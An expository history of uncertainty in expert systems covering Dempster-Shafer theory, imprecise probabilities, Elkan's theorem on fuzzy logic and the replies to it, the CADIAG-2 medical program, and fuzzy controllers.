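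Zadeh attacked the rule that Dempster-Shafer theory uses to combine evidence from independent sources. In his best-known example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for each pair of diagnoses, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 1. The only pair that agrees is tumour with tumour, so its weight of 0.0001 becomes 1. By this rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, though both doctors thought that very unlikely. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) worked out the implications for the rule by treating the theory as a matter of retrieving records from a database.

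The example is less damaging than it looks, because a Bayesian who started from equal priors and multiplied the same numbers would reach the same conclusion. Each doctor has ruled out the other's preferred diagnosis, and if both are right only the tumour is left. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis a chance of 0.001, taken from the 0.99, the tumour's probability falls from 1 to about 0.05, with meningitis and concussion at about 0.48 each. The main danger is that the scaling hides the conflict. The program has discarded 99.99 per cent of the weight, so it should question the doctors before it reports anything.

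The number of weights can make belief functions hard to use in practice. Ten diseases form 1,023 groups, any of which may have its own weight. John Lemmer argued in Clark and colleagues that experts would find these weights much harder to supply than probabilities, partly because their meaning is less intuitive. Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, also saw difficulties in replacing MYCIN's scheme with belief functions. He thought they need more structure than a plain collection of if-then rules can provide, and that someone has to design the argument as well as supply the numbers.

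### Separate prices for buying and selling

Walley compared Bayesian probability, belief functions, possibility measures and a more general theory of lower and upper probabilities, which he preferred. He used six criteria: a clear interpretation, the ability to express imprecision, justified rules of calculation, consistency, ease of obtaining the numbers, and ease of computing. Bayesian probability did very well on interpretation, rules and consistency, and poorly on imprecision and on obtaining the numbers. MYCIN had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its numbers were easy to obtain and the system was easy to run, but nobody could say clearly what a certainty factor meant.

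Walley rejects a premise of the Bayesian betting argument, that a person must have one price for both buying and selling a ticket. He calls this the "dogma of precision". If we know only that an urn contains coloured balls, no exact price is right for a ticket on red. It is rational to buy only when the ticket is cheap, sell only when it is expensive, and decline to bet in between. The highest buying price is the lower probability, and the lowest selling price is the upper probability.

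The traveller who lost 40 dollars can use this idea. If the probability of rain is 0.6 and that of a late train is 0.5, and the traveller does not know how the two are related, the probability of both is between 0.1 and 0.5. The same limits apply to rain and a punctual train. A person who pays at most 10 dollars for each of the tickets on these combinations, and sells the one on rain for 60, cannot suffer a sure loss. Walley thus still requires degrees of belief to be consistent, but does not require each to be a single number. Belief functions and possibility measures are mathematically special kinds of lower and upper probabilities. Walley considered each useful for particular problems, but thought only the general theory was broad enough for the most common kinds of uncertainty.

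A range of probabilities can leave a decision unresolved. Suppose it is worth leaving home early if the chance of rain and a late train is above 0.3. A probability of 0.35 means the traveller should leave early, but a range from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the choice open. Cheeseman had defended maximum entropy by arguing that many decisions need a definite value. When the range is too wide, someone still has to choose, but Walley's theory at least makes it clear that the evidence did not determine the choice.

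### Exceptions in place of numbers

In *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, Doyle (1983) doubted that experts' judgements needed numbers. He observed that experts readily state a rule but hesitate to put a figure on it, and give different figures on different days. Most systems performed the same when their builders changed the figures by up to 30 per cent, as MYCIN had when Clancey and Cooper rounded its certainty factors. Doyle inferred that the figures stood for exceptions that the expert knew about but had not listed.

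One rule for an investment adviser concluded, with a strength of 0.8, that a client in the 50 per cent tax bracket who studies the market should buy high-technology shares. Doyle would drop the 0.8 and have the program draw the conclusion unless its data include a reason not to, such as the client being about to retire (an invented example). The expert finds the exceptions by watching the program fail on test cases. This takes more work at the start than writing 0.8, but Doyle expected the total to be no greater, since improving a numerical system means finding the same cases. Explanations also become more useful, because they name the assumptions behind a conclusion, whereas MYCIN could explain a number only by citing other numbers.

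Doyle admitted that some probabilities, such as those from physical measurements, do not break down into exceptions, and he had no complete solution for them. Cheeseman raised a broader difficulty, which is that reasoning without numbers can identify the most probable hypothesis, but when there are many hypotheses, even that one may be very improbable. This does no harm if we have to pick one, but a geologist who is free not to drill needs to know whether the best site has a one in two or a one in fifty chance of containing ore.

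## Calculating the degree of a compound statement from its parts

MYCIN, PROSPECTOR and the simplest form of fuzzy logic all gave an "and" statement the minimum of its parts' degrees and an "or" statement the maximum, whatever the parts were about. This was a weakness, because the right degree often depends on how the parts are related.

### What two probabilities leave open

Suppose a warehouse holds 100 melons, of which 50 are red inside and 80 are green outside. A melon picked at random is red inside with probability 0.5 and green outside with probability 0.8. Only 20 melons are not green outside, so at least 30 of the 50 red ones are also green, and at most all 50 are.

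| How the colours are related | Red and green | Red or green |
|---|---|---|
| Every red melon is green | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The colours are independent | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Every melon that is not green is red | 0.3 | 1 |

The probability of "A and B" is at most the lower of the probabilities of A and B, and at least their sum minus 1 (or 0, if that is negative). The exact value is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. This second probability is 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the three rows, and the programs did not take it as input. The minimum and the maximum always give the values in the first row.

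The error can grow with the number of conditions. If a rule has ten conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, the minimum is still 0.9. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all ten hold is only 0.35, and if they are dependent, it can be as low as 0.

### The watermelon

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, criticized fixed rules of this kind in a conference paper, *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993), which also surveyed the fuzzy systems then in use. A revised version appeared in a journal under the same title, with fifteen replies and a response from Elkan (Elkan, Berenji et al., 1994).

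The revised paper gives an example in which a watermelon is defined as red inside and green outside. The evidence that a certain melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan objects that, among melons, a red inside and a green outside reinforce each other as signs of a watermelon, so the strength should be above 0.5.

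Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that this was a strange demand, since probability would not satisfy it either. The probability of "red and green" cannot exceed the probability of "red". They are right if 0.5 and 0.8 are both current probabilities, but Elkan left "strength of evidence" undefined, and the example can be read another way.

Suppose half the melons in a market are watermelons, which are red inside and green outside, and the rest are cantaloupes, which are orange inside and tan outside. Tapping a melon tells us nothing about its inside, so the probability that it is red inside stays at 0.5. A glance in poor light then raises the probability that it is green outside to 0.8. Every green melon in this market is red inside, so the probability of a red inside also rises to 0.8, as does the probability that the melon is a watermelon. Taking the minimum of 0.5 and 0.8 gives the wrong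 answer, 0.5, because that figure for the inside dates from before we looked at the outside.

Suppose instead that the glance had suggested a tan skin, with strength 0.8, and we want to know whether the melon is red inside and tan outside. The minimum is again 0.5, but the correct answer is 0 because the market has no such melons. The correct answer has changed although the two strengths are the same, so finding it requires knowledge of melons.

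Ronald Yager, a fuzzy set researcher, replied that fuzzy logic has other ways to combine degrees. One family, the uninorms, has a neutral value. Combining a degree with the neutral value leaves it unchanged, two degrees above it reinforce each other upwards, and two degrees below it reinforce each other downwards. With a neutral value of 0.5, the watermelon gets 0.8, as in the market. MYCIN's revised rule for combining evidence behaves the same way around its neutral value of 0. But a uninorm would also give 0.8 to the melon that is red inside and tan outside, so the builder still needs some knowledge of melons to choose the right operator. Vadiee and Jamshidi, who also defended fuzzy logic, accepted this and wrote that operators depend on context and that builders can learn them from the expert. This method is workable, but it gives up the convenience of a fixed rule.

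B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, had encountered the problem in medical diagnosis in the 1980s. A program with a fixed rule must combine two blood tests for liver disease in the same way as two tests for heart disease if the evidence is equally strong. The doctors Chandrasekaran's group studied combined evidence differently from one decision to the next, so the group wrote separate combining rules for each decision. Chandrasekaran criticized Bayesian methods, certainty factors and Dempster–Shafer theory for using a fixed rule. For Bayesian methods, this criticism is fair only when a program assumes independence everywhere, because the probability of B given A can be different for every pair of statements.

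### Elkan's theorem

The watermelon shows that the minimum can give a poor answer. Elkan's theorem was meant to show something worse, that the rules of fuzzy logic leave hardly any degrees to calculate with. It makes four assumptions, where t(A) is the degree of truth of A:

1. t(A and B) is the lower of t(A) and t(B).
2. t(A or B) is the higher of t(A) and t(B).
3. t(not A) = 1 − t(A).
4. Logically equivalent statements have the same degree.

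Elkan applies the fourth assumption to two ways of saying "if A, then B". One is "not (A and not B)", meaning that A never holds without B. The other is "B or (not A and not B)", meaning that either B holds or neither does. In classical logic, where every statement is true or false, both are false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. The theorem is that if the two must also have equal degrees in fuzzy logic for all statements A and B, then t(B) is always either t(A) or 1 − t(A).

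Let A have degree 0.2 and B have degree 0.3. The formulas "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" should have equal degrees because they are equivalent in classical logic. "A and not B" gets the lower of 0.2 and 0.7, so the first formula gets 0.8. "Not A and not B" gets the lower of 0.8 and 0.7, so the second formula gets the higher of 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.7. The two degrees differ, so no two statements can have the degrees 0.2 and 0.3.

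To prove the theorem in general, let a = t(A) and b = t(B). The degree of "not (A and not B)" is the higher of 1 − a and b. The degree of "B or (not A and not B)" is b or the lower of 1 − a and 1 − b, whichever is higher. If b is at least 1 − a, both degrees are b. If b is less than 1 − a, the first formula has degree 1 − a, and the second has the same degree exactly when b is no greater than a. The two degrees therefore differ exactly when a < b < 1 − a.

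The equivalence must hold for any two statements, so we can replace A with "not A", or swap A and B. Each substitution rules out more combinations of degrees.

| In place of A | In place of B | Combinations excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | a < b < 1 − a |
| not A | B | 1 − a < b < a |
| B | A | b < a < 1 − b |
| not B | A | 1 − b < a < b |

If we plot a and b along the sides of a square, the diagonals divide it into four triangles, and each row of the table excludes one of them. Only the diagonals remain, where b = a or b = 1 − a, which completes the proof. If one statement has degree 0.2, every other statement must have degree 0.2 or 0.8. If any statement is completely true, such as "2 + 2 = 4", every statement must have degree 1 or 0. This is what Elkan meant when he wrote that fuzzy logic "collapses mathematically to two-valued logic".

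### Dubois and Prade's earlier result

Dubois and Prade had published a more general result in 1988, which Elkan cites. They showed that if statements obey all the laws of classical logic, and continuous functions determine the degree of every compound from the degrees of its parts, then every degree is 0 or 1. Elkan's theorem assumes only one classical law, but it applies to particular rules for "and", "or" and "not", while Dubois and Prade's result covers a whole class of rules.

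Suppose a statement A has degree 0.5 and "not A" also has degree 0.5. In classical logic, "A and A" means the same as A, so it should have degree 0.5, while "A and not A" is a contradiction and should have degree 0. A truth-functional rule calculates the degree of each compound only from the degrees of its parts, which are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so it must give both compounds the same degree and cannot match classical logic on both.

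| Rule for "and" | "A and A" | "A and not A" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the degrees | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 |
| Required by classical logic | 0.5 | 0 |

The same problem arises with other degrees, provided that raising the degree of a part never lowers the degree of the whole. If A has degree 0.2, "A and A" must also have degree 0.2. Replacing the second A with "not A" raises the degree of that part from 0.2 to 0.8, so "A and not A" must have a degree of at least 0.2, although it should have 0.

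Designers of a fuzzy logic therefore have to give up some classical law, but they can choose which. If they use the minimum for "and", they give up the law that contradictions are completely false. Klir and Yuan pointed out that other fuzzy logics keep that law but give up the law that "A and A" is the same as A. In *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, Trillas and Alsina (2001) showed that fuzzy logic can even keep Elkan's equivalence if it gives up De Morgan's laws, by which "not (A and B)" means "not A or not B".

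### Was the equivalence ever part of fuzzy logic?

Most of the replies to the theorem rejected its fourth assumption. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that no author on fuzzy sets had seriously considered borrowing equivalence from classical logic. Several others, including Zadeh, pointed out that the equivalence amounts to the law of excluded middle ("B or not B" is always true). The formula "B or (not A and not B)" has the same degree as "(B or not A) and (B or not B)", even in fuzzy logic. When B has degree 0.3, "B or not B" has degree 0.7, which is why Elkan's formula got 0.7 instead of 0.8.

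Yager and Enrique Ruspini, a researcher at SRI International, also thought the fourth assumption was backwards, because logicians usually call two formulas equivalent when they have the same degree whatever the degrees of their parts. By that definition the assumption is automatically true and harmless, and the calculation with 0.2 and 0.3 shows only that Elkan's two formulas are not equivalent in fuzzy logic. Many classical laws still hold under the minimum and maximum, and Ruspini listed them, including De Morgan's laws and the laws for reordering and regrouping a series of "ands".

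This reply refutes the claim that fuzzy logic collapses, because a program that calculates every degree from the first three assumptions can use any number between 0 and 1 without contradicting itself.

Elkan argued that giving up excluded middle was not enough. Intuitionistic logic also lacks this law, since "A or not A" holds there only when there is a proof of one or the other. Yet adding its equivalences to fuzzy logic still causes a collapse, because "not not (A or not A)" is valid in intuitionistic logic. In fuzzy logic, subtracting from 1 twice restores the original degree, so the two negations cancel and excluded middle returns. Ruspini answered that "not" has a different meaning in each logic, and that mixing their laws proves only that the logics differ.

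Elkan replied to his critics that everyone in the field knows to avoid excluded middle, but a programmer who rewrites a set of rules to make it run faster might use the other equivalence without noticing. One of the critics, Hamid Berenji of the NASA Ames Research Center, had mentioned a rewriting of this kind. Engineers often merge "if A, then (if B, then C)" into "if A and B, then C". Suppose A and B each have degree 0.5, C has degree 0, and the rules use Łukasiewicz's operator, min(1, 1 − a + b). "If B, then C" gets 0.5, so the nested rule gets min(1, 1 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. In the merged rule, "A and B" gets 0.5 under the minimum, so the rule gets only min(1, 1 − 0.5 + 0) = 0.5.

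There are two ways to make the merger safe. The first keeps the minimum and defines "if A, then B" as the higher of 1 − a and b, which gives both rules 0.5. The second keeps Łukasiewicz's operator and replaces the minimum with the sum of the degrees minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. "A and B" then gets 0, and both rules get 1. Logicians call this kind of "and" strong conjunction. Hájek (2005) notes that Zadeh's fuzzy logic of 1975 had Łukasiewicz's implication but no strong conjunction.

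### Fuzzy logics with proofs

Jeff Pelletier, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, doubted that fuzzy logic was a usable logic. Its supporters had described how to calculate degrees but had mostly neglected axioms and rules of inference. In 1962 Bruno Scarpellini had proved that no finite procedure can list all the valid formulas of Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic once it includes "all" and "some". Pelletier thought that a logic with finitely many truth values would do everything the engineers wanted and would have proper proofs. His suggestion was reasonable for expert systems too, since MYCIN's prescriptions had held up when its certainty factors were rounded.

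Mathematicians have since done much of the work that Pelletier found missing. An earlier entry on fuzzy logic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names a 1998 book by the Czech logician Petr Hájek as the basic text. The entry describes a basic fuzzy logic and three stronger systems, named after Łukasiewicz, Kurt Gödel and the product rule. In each system the designer chooses a rule for "and" and derives the matching rule for "if" from it, which makes it valid to merge nested rules. For example, using the minimum for "and" gives Gödel's "if", where "if a then b" has degree 1 when b is at least a, and degree b otherwise.

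These logics have axioms and rules of inference, and for compounds built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", every formula that always has degree 1 has a proof. Scarpellini's result still holds for Łukasiewicz's logic with "all" and "some". Hájek got around it by allowing more general scales of truth values than the numbers from 0 to 1. The logics answer the charge of incoherence because they define exactly which rewritings a programmer can safely make, but they do not settle whether a doctor's degrees should obey them.

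### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Dubois, Prade and Smets thought that Elkan had confused vagueness with uncertainty. If a man 1.75 metres tall is tall to degree 0.5, then 0.5 is a degree of truth. A degree of belief applies when a statement is either true or false but we do not know which. The three credited the distinction to Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjectivist view of probability, who saw in the 1930s that degrees of belief cannot be truth-functional.

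An example from a reply hostile to fuzzy logic shows why the distinction matters. John Doe was on an airliner that crashed in a remote place, and we do not know whether anyone survived. DeSilva and Attikiouzel, of the University of Western Australia, gave "John Doe is alive" a degree of 0.5, which makes "John Doe is dead" 0.5 too. By the minimum rule, "John Doe is both dead and alive" also gets 0.5, which they took as a refutation of fuzzy logic. But "alive" has no borderline cases here, and the 0.5 measures our ignorance. By contrast, "tall and not tall" can sensibly have degree 0.5, because it can describe a borderline case.

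Possibility theory handles the John Doe case correctly, because it gives "dead and alive" a possibility of 0 even when "dead" and "alive" are each fully possible. Under each measure of belief, the degrees of some compound statements can be calculated from those of their parts, as the table shows.

| Measure | Does A determine "not A"? | Do A and B determine "A or B"? | Do A and B determine "A and B"? |
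|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth in fuzzy logic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability | Yes | No | No |
| Possibility | No | Yes | No |
| Certainty | No | No | Yes |

The distinction between degrees of truth and degrees of belief answers Elkan's objection to fixed rules when fuzzy logic describes vague words. The objection still applies to MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, which applied the minimum to degrees of belief in statements that are either true or false, such as whether an organism was rod-shaped or a mineral was present. It also applies to any fuzzy system that treats an expert's doubt as a degree of truth. Zadeh agreed, and repeated the earlier objection to programs that combine rules by assuming independence.

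Elkan answered that AI researchers had not forgotten the distinction but doubted that it was sharp or uniquely important. Like Gaines and Cheeseman, Elkan suggested that the degree to which 1.80 metres is "tall" might itself be a probability. If Elkan is right, truth-functional rules are doubtful even for vague words. Suppose that 70 of 100 speakers would call a man tall and 40 would call him thin. As with the melons, the number who would call him both could be anywhere from 10 to 40. Taking the smaller of the two figures is right only when one group contains the other, as with "tall" and "very tall", since everyone who calls a man very tall also calls him tall.

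### Later assessments

In *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) gave much simpler proofs of Elkan's results and used them to argue that Elkan's claims against fuzzy logic are unwarranted. One short proof considers the case where A is completely false. Then "not (A and not B)" has degree 1, and "B or (not A and not B)" has the same degree as "B or not B". Requiring the two to be equal therefore means requiring excluded middle, which no fuzzy logician using the minimum and maximum would accept.

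Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* (2008), also rejected Elkan's conclusions, but argued that rejecting them does not justify using fuzzy logic, because its supporters still have to explain why it is the right model of vagueness or uncertainty. Gerla (2017) still asked whether mathematical fuzzy logic had achieved its main aim of modeling vagueness as successfully as probability theory models uncertainty.

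No single rule for "and" seems right even for vague statements. Suppose Ann is tall to degree 0.5 and Bob, who is slightly taller, to degree 0.6. The minimum rule gives "Ann is tall and Bob is not" a degree of 0.4, although nobody could sensibly call Ann tall and deny it of someone taller. Strong conjunction correctly gives 0. But if Carl is rich to degree 0.4, strong conjunction also gives 0 to "Ann is tall and Carl is rich". Height and wealth are unrelated, and the minimum rule's answer of 0.4 seems much more reasonable. The two parts have degrees 0.5 and 0.4 in both examples, so we can choose between the rules only by considering what the statements mean.

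## Fuzzy expert systems and fuzzy controllers in practice

While the argument over "and" went on, engineers and doctors used fuzzy sets to build a few expert systems and a great many controllers, which are small programs that continuously adjust a machine. The medical program CADIAG-2 is among the best documented of the expert systems. The controllers succeeded far more widely than the expert systems, and critics and supporters of fuzzy logic disagreed about why.

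### Symptoms by degree

Klaus-Peter Adlassnig and colleagues in Vienna began the CADIAG programs around 1980. According to Ciabattoni, Picado Muiño and colleagues (2012), the first version, CADIAG-1, used ordinary two-valued logic, in which a pattern of symptoms implied a disease. Adlassnig's *Fuzzy Set Theory in Medicine* (1984) points out that many laboratory results fall on the border between normal and abnormal.

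CADIAG-2 therefore gives each symptom a degree between 0 and 1. Its fuzzy interpreter converts measurements into degrees. For example, a potassium level of 5.3 millimoles per litre counts as "increased" to degree 0.6 and as "greatly increased" to degree 0. Every patient with that level gets the same degrees. A symptom that nobody has examined gets a special mark instead of a degree, to distinguish it from an absent one.

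### Frequency, strength and points

Each rule in CADIAG-2 can carry two numbers. The frequency of occurrence is the proportion of patients with the disease who have the symptom, and the strength of confirmation is the proportion of patients with the symptom who have the disease. Adlassnig gives these examples.

| Finding | Disease | Frequency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ultrasound of the pancreas | Pancreatic cancer | Often (0.75) | Weak (0.25) |
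| Tophi (lumps of uric acid crystals) | Gout | Seldom (0.25) | Always (1.00) |
| Back pain, stiff lower spine and reduced chest expansion in a man aged 20 to 40 | Ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine | Not given | Very strong (0.90) |

An expert can choose a word, which the program converts into a number. For example, "often" covers proportions from 0.68 to 0.82, and the program uses 0.75. The program can also calculate both proportions from the records of patients with confirmed diagnoses.

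CADIAG-2 diagnoses with Zadeh's compositional rule. For each symptom it takes the lower of the symptom's degree and the rule's strength, then uses the highest of these values for the disease. Suppose that increased potassium, present to degree 0.6, suggests some disease with strength 0.25. The result is 0.25, the same as if the symptom were fully present, whereas MYCIN's multiplication would give 0.15.

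A result of exactly 1 confirms the disease, and anything from 0.10 to 0.99 makes it a possible diagnosis. The program excludes a disease if the patient definitely has a symptom that never occurs with it, or definitely lacks one that always occurs with it.

Taking the highest result means that weak signs do not add up. Four fully present symptoms with a strength of 0.25 each still give 0.25, while MYCIN's rule for combining evidence would give 0.68. Adlassnig therefore added a points score to rank the possible diagnoses. Each of the patient's symptoms that appears in the rules for a disease adds points to that disease's score, with a weight of 0.91 on strength and 0.09 on frequency. A clearly abnormal ultrasound would add 0.91 × 0.25 + 0.09 × 0.75, or about 0.3, to the score for pancreatic cancer. Adlassnig called the score heuristic, but because it is a weighted sum, it lets weak signs add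 up.

The two numbers on a rule are proportions, so a probabilist would expect the program to treat them as probabilities. Picado Muiño, in *The (Probabilistic) Logical Content of CADIAG2*, interprets the rules as statements of conditional probability and builds a probabilistic account of the program's inference. On this reading, the 0.6 for increased potassium is a degree of truth and the 0.25 on the rule is a probability, yet CADIAG-2 takes the lower of the two as if they were on the same scale.

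### What the Vienna tests measured

Adlassnig reports two tests of CADIAG-2. The larger used data from 169 patients at a rheumatological hospital who had rheumatoid arthritis, Sjögren's disease, lupus, Reiter's disease or scleroderma. The program confirmed the hospital consultant's diagnosis in 77 per cent of the cases. Most of the other patients were in the early stages of a disease or were in hospital only to have their drugs checked. The program at least listed a possible diagnosis for nearly all the early cases.

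That is a good result, but it is little evidence for or against fuzzy logic. The program confirms a diagnosis only if the result is exactly 1. Because the result is the lower of two numbers, both must be 1, so the symptom must be fully present and the rule must be certain. A two-valued program such as CADIAG-1 could have applied the same rules and confirmed the same diagnoses. The test also included only patients with one of the five diseases, so it could not show how often the program would find a rheumatic disease in someone who had none.

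The second test used data from 31 patients with diseases of the pancreas. The program confirmed cancer in two, using a biopsy result with a strength of 1. For the rest, fuzzy inference decided only which diseases were eligible, and Adlassnig ranked these by points, calculated as a weighted sum. The clinical diagnosis came first in half of these cases, second in 21 per cent, third in 11 per cent and fourth in 7 per cent, and the program missed it in 11 per cent. Nobody had checked the clinical diagnoses by examining tissue, so some of the program's apparent mistakes may have been the doctors' mistakes.

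### System Z-II and other shells

Other researchers built shells, which, like EMYCIN, are expert systems without the expert knowledge. In 1988, Leung and Lam described System Z-II, a shell from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, in *Fuzzy Concepts in Expert Systems*. They and others used it to build expert systems for medical diagnosis, psychoanalysis, risk analysis and advising students on courses.

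Z-II took its fuzzy sets, hedges and compositional rule from Zadeh, and its backward chaining and certainty factors from MYCIN. A fact could therefore be both vague, as in "John is rather tall", and uncertain, with a certainty factor of 0.8. The factor could itself be vague, such as "around 0.7", which the program stored as a fuzzy number. MYCIN's builders had admitted that their certainty factors could not represent this kind of remark.

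If a rule's condition and conclusion are both vague, Z-II calculates a new fuzzy set for the conclusion and multiplies the certainties separately. From "if the price is high, then the profit is good" (0.9) and "the price is very high" (0.8), it concludes that the profit is very good (0.72). Z-II's default operator allows this because it matches a price most strongly with a profit of the same degree, whereas none of the three operators in the earlier fever example could turn "very high" into "very large". For example, a price that is high to degree 0.6 goes with a profit that is good to degree 0.6. That price is very high to degree 0.36, so the profit gets 0.36, which is also its degree in "very good". Z-II then looks for the English phrase closest to the resulting fuzzy set.

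When a rule's condition is vague but its conclusion is exact, Z-II has no fuzzy set to adjust, so it multiplies the certainty by the degree to which the fact matches the condition. In the fever example, "nearly high" matches "high" to degree 0.6. If a rule recommends a blood test for a high fever with certainty 0.9, and the nurse is certain that the fever is nearly high, the recommendation gets a certainty of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Leung and Lam had set out to keep vagueness and uncertainty distinct, but this step turns the vagueness of the nurse's description into uncertainty about the blood test.

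They also mention FProlog, a version of Prolog in which facts can carry a numerical truth value. The builders of another shell, Milord, later replaced fuzzy logic with logics with a finite number of truth values, which is what Pelletier recommended.

### One step of a fuzzy controller

A controller has an easier task than a diagnostic program. It reads its sensors, calculates one adjustment, and repeats this moments later. Suppose that a controller regulates the heat under a boiler with two rules. (The figures are invented.)

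1. If the pressure is slightly high and steady, make a small cut in the heat.
2. If the pressure is much too high and rising, make a large cut in the heat.

The sensors give exact readings, which the membership functions convert into degrees. Suppose the pressure is slightly high to degree 0.4 and much too high to degree 0.6, and that it is steady to degree 0.7 and rising to degree 0.3. The first rule then applies to degree 0.4, the lower of 0.4 and 0.7, and the second applies to degree 0.3, the lower of 0.6 and 0.3. The controller limits each rule's conclusion to that rule's degree, then takes the higher of the two resulting values for each possible cut.

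| Cut in the heat | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small cut" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Large cut" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rule 1, limited to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2, limited to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both rules | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

To get one number for the valve, the controller averages the cuts, weighted by the last row, and reduces the heat by about 24 per cent. If the pressure then becomes steady to degree 0.4 and rising to degree 0.6, the cut grows to 27 per cent. With sharp boundaries between the conditions, the controller would jump from a small cut to a large one.

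Many controllers use a shorter method that Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno proposed in 1985. Each rule concludes with a number, say 10 per cent and 40 per cent, and the controller averages these, weighted by the degrees 0.4 and 0.3, to get 23 per cent. Dubois, Prade and Smets point out in Elkan and colleagues that this calculation only interpolates between typical responses and has nothing to do with uncertainty.

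### From the steam engine to the camcorder

Mamdani and Assilian built the first fuzzy controller in 1974. Gaines and Shaw recount that the two were originally studying machine learning, not fuzzy logic, on a real steam engine, and that a controller with no initial knowledge learned nothing useful before the engine ran out of water. They then gave it an operator's rules to start with, which they translated into fuzzy sets. One rule called for a big reduction in heat if the pressure was far above its target and was not falling quickly.

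These rules compared favourably with a carefully tuned PID controller, the standard industrial type, which calculates its correction from the error's size, accumulation over time and rate of change. They worked so well that learning became pointless, and when Mamdani and Assilian let the machine go on learning, its performance got worse.

Industrial operators already worked by rules of this kind. Gaines and Shaw quote an instruction from a lime kiln training manual to reduce both the kiln speed and the fuel when the temperature of the burning zone is "drastically low", but to increase the fuel and the fan speed when it is "slightly low". A fuzzy controller could use such instructions with little change. The Danish company F. L. Smidth applied the method to cement kilns around 1980, and other engineers used it in iron smelting, where many had thought effective automatic control impossible.

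In 1987 a fuzzy controller from Hitachi began driving trains on the new subway in Sendai, Japan. Around 1990 Japanese manufacturers built fuzzy controllers into washing machines, vacuum cleaners and cameras. Matsushita used one to steady the picture in a camcorder. Honda put one in the automatic transmission of its 1994 Accord, though it called the method "grade logic" in its brochures. By then a dozen companies were selling chips or software for fuzzy control, according to a list in Zadeh's reply to Elkan, and one of the chips could evaluate 30 million rules a second.

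### Elkan's search for fuzzy expert systems

Zadeh proposed fuzzy logic for expert systems in 1983. A decade later, Elkan searched the abstracts in two databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. All the systems in actual use described at a 1992 conference on fuzzy systems were controllers. Of the 16 deployed systems described at a 1993 conference on innovative applications of AI, three used fuzzy logic in some way. Those three assigned degrees of membership to their inputs but drew their conclusions by other methods.

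Several of the replies offered counterexamples, which Elkan checked against the published papers.

| System | Named by | What Elkan found |
|---|---|---|
| CADIAG-2 | Dubois, Prade and Smets; Zadeh | In clinical trials |
| Taiger | Dubois, Prade and Smets | No claim of deployment |
| RUM | Dubois, Prade and Smets | A development tool, whose only published application was a prototype |
| Milord | Dubois, Prade and Smets | A shell |
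| OPAL, for factory scheduling | Dubois, Prade and Smets | Under development |
| FRIL | Zadeh | A programming language |
| Yamaichi fund, for trading securities | Zadeh | Tested only |

Zadeh also cited systems for acupuncture and road maintenance, but Elkan could not obtain those papers. Vadiee and Jamshidi objected that companies kept most real applications secret, as Gaines and Shaw had said of industrial expert systems in general. This secrecy weakens any argument from published reports, but it affected every method, and companies did publish accounts of other deployed systems. The survey is therefore fair evidence that fuzzy expert systems were rare, though not that none existed.

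CADIAG-2 is the most serious of the counterexamples. It had a large body of medical knowledge and reasoned with Zadeh's compositional rule, and its builders had tested it on patients' data. Elkan conceded that the work was impressive and that medical systems are especially hard to deploy. A survey limited to deployed systems would also have excluded MYCIN, the most famous expert system, because it never went into routine clinical use. The survey shows that hospitals had not adopted CADIAG-2, but this does not mean that the program's reasoning was unsound.

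Trials of the program continued for a long time. *A prospective evaluation of the medical consultation system CADIAG-II/RHEUMA* (Leitich, 2001) assessed it with 54 patients at an outpatient clinic. This was a harder setting than the hospital because, under the program's rules, a symptom's strength of confirmation falls where the disease is less common. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with a disease have some symptom and 20 per cent of other people do. If half the patients have the disease, the strength is 0.8, but if one in ten has it, the strength is 0.31. A rule that is accurate in a specialist hospital can therefore mislead elsewhere, which is the familiar difficulty with prior probabilities.

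*CADIAG-IV/Rheumatology* describes a later version by the same developers, which works over the internet and also manages patients' records. According to the paper, one of the programs' main benefits is that they make doctors more aware of rare diseases. A list of possible diagnoses can do that even if the numbers beside the diagnoses are rough.

### Why the controllers worked

Elkan thought the success of fuzzy controllers had little to do with fuzzy logic. Most had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. The rules linked sensor readings to adjustments, and no rule used another's conclusion as its premise. Engineers or learning algorithms then tuned the numbers until the machine ran well.

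These features make it possible to solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out what to change inside a system when we know only how well the whole performs. When a controller with 20 unchained rules makes a bad adjustment, the fault lies in the few rules that applied at that moment. The numbers in the rules vary continuously, so the engineer can make a small correction and watch its effect. Elkan argued that any other method with rules and adjustable numbers would work as well, and cited one that had already controlled a simulated spacecraft.

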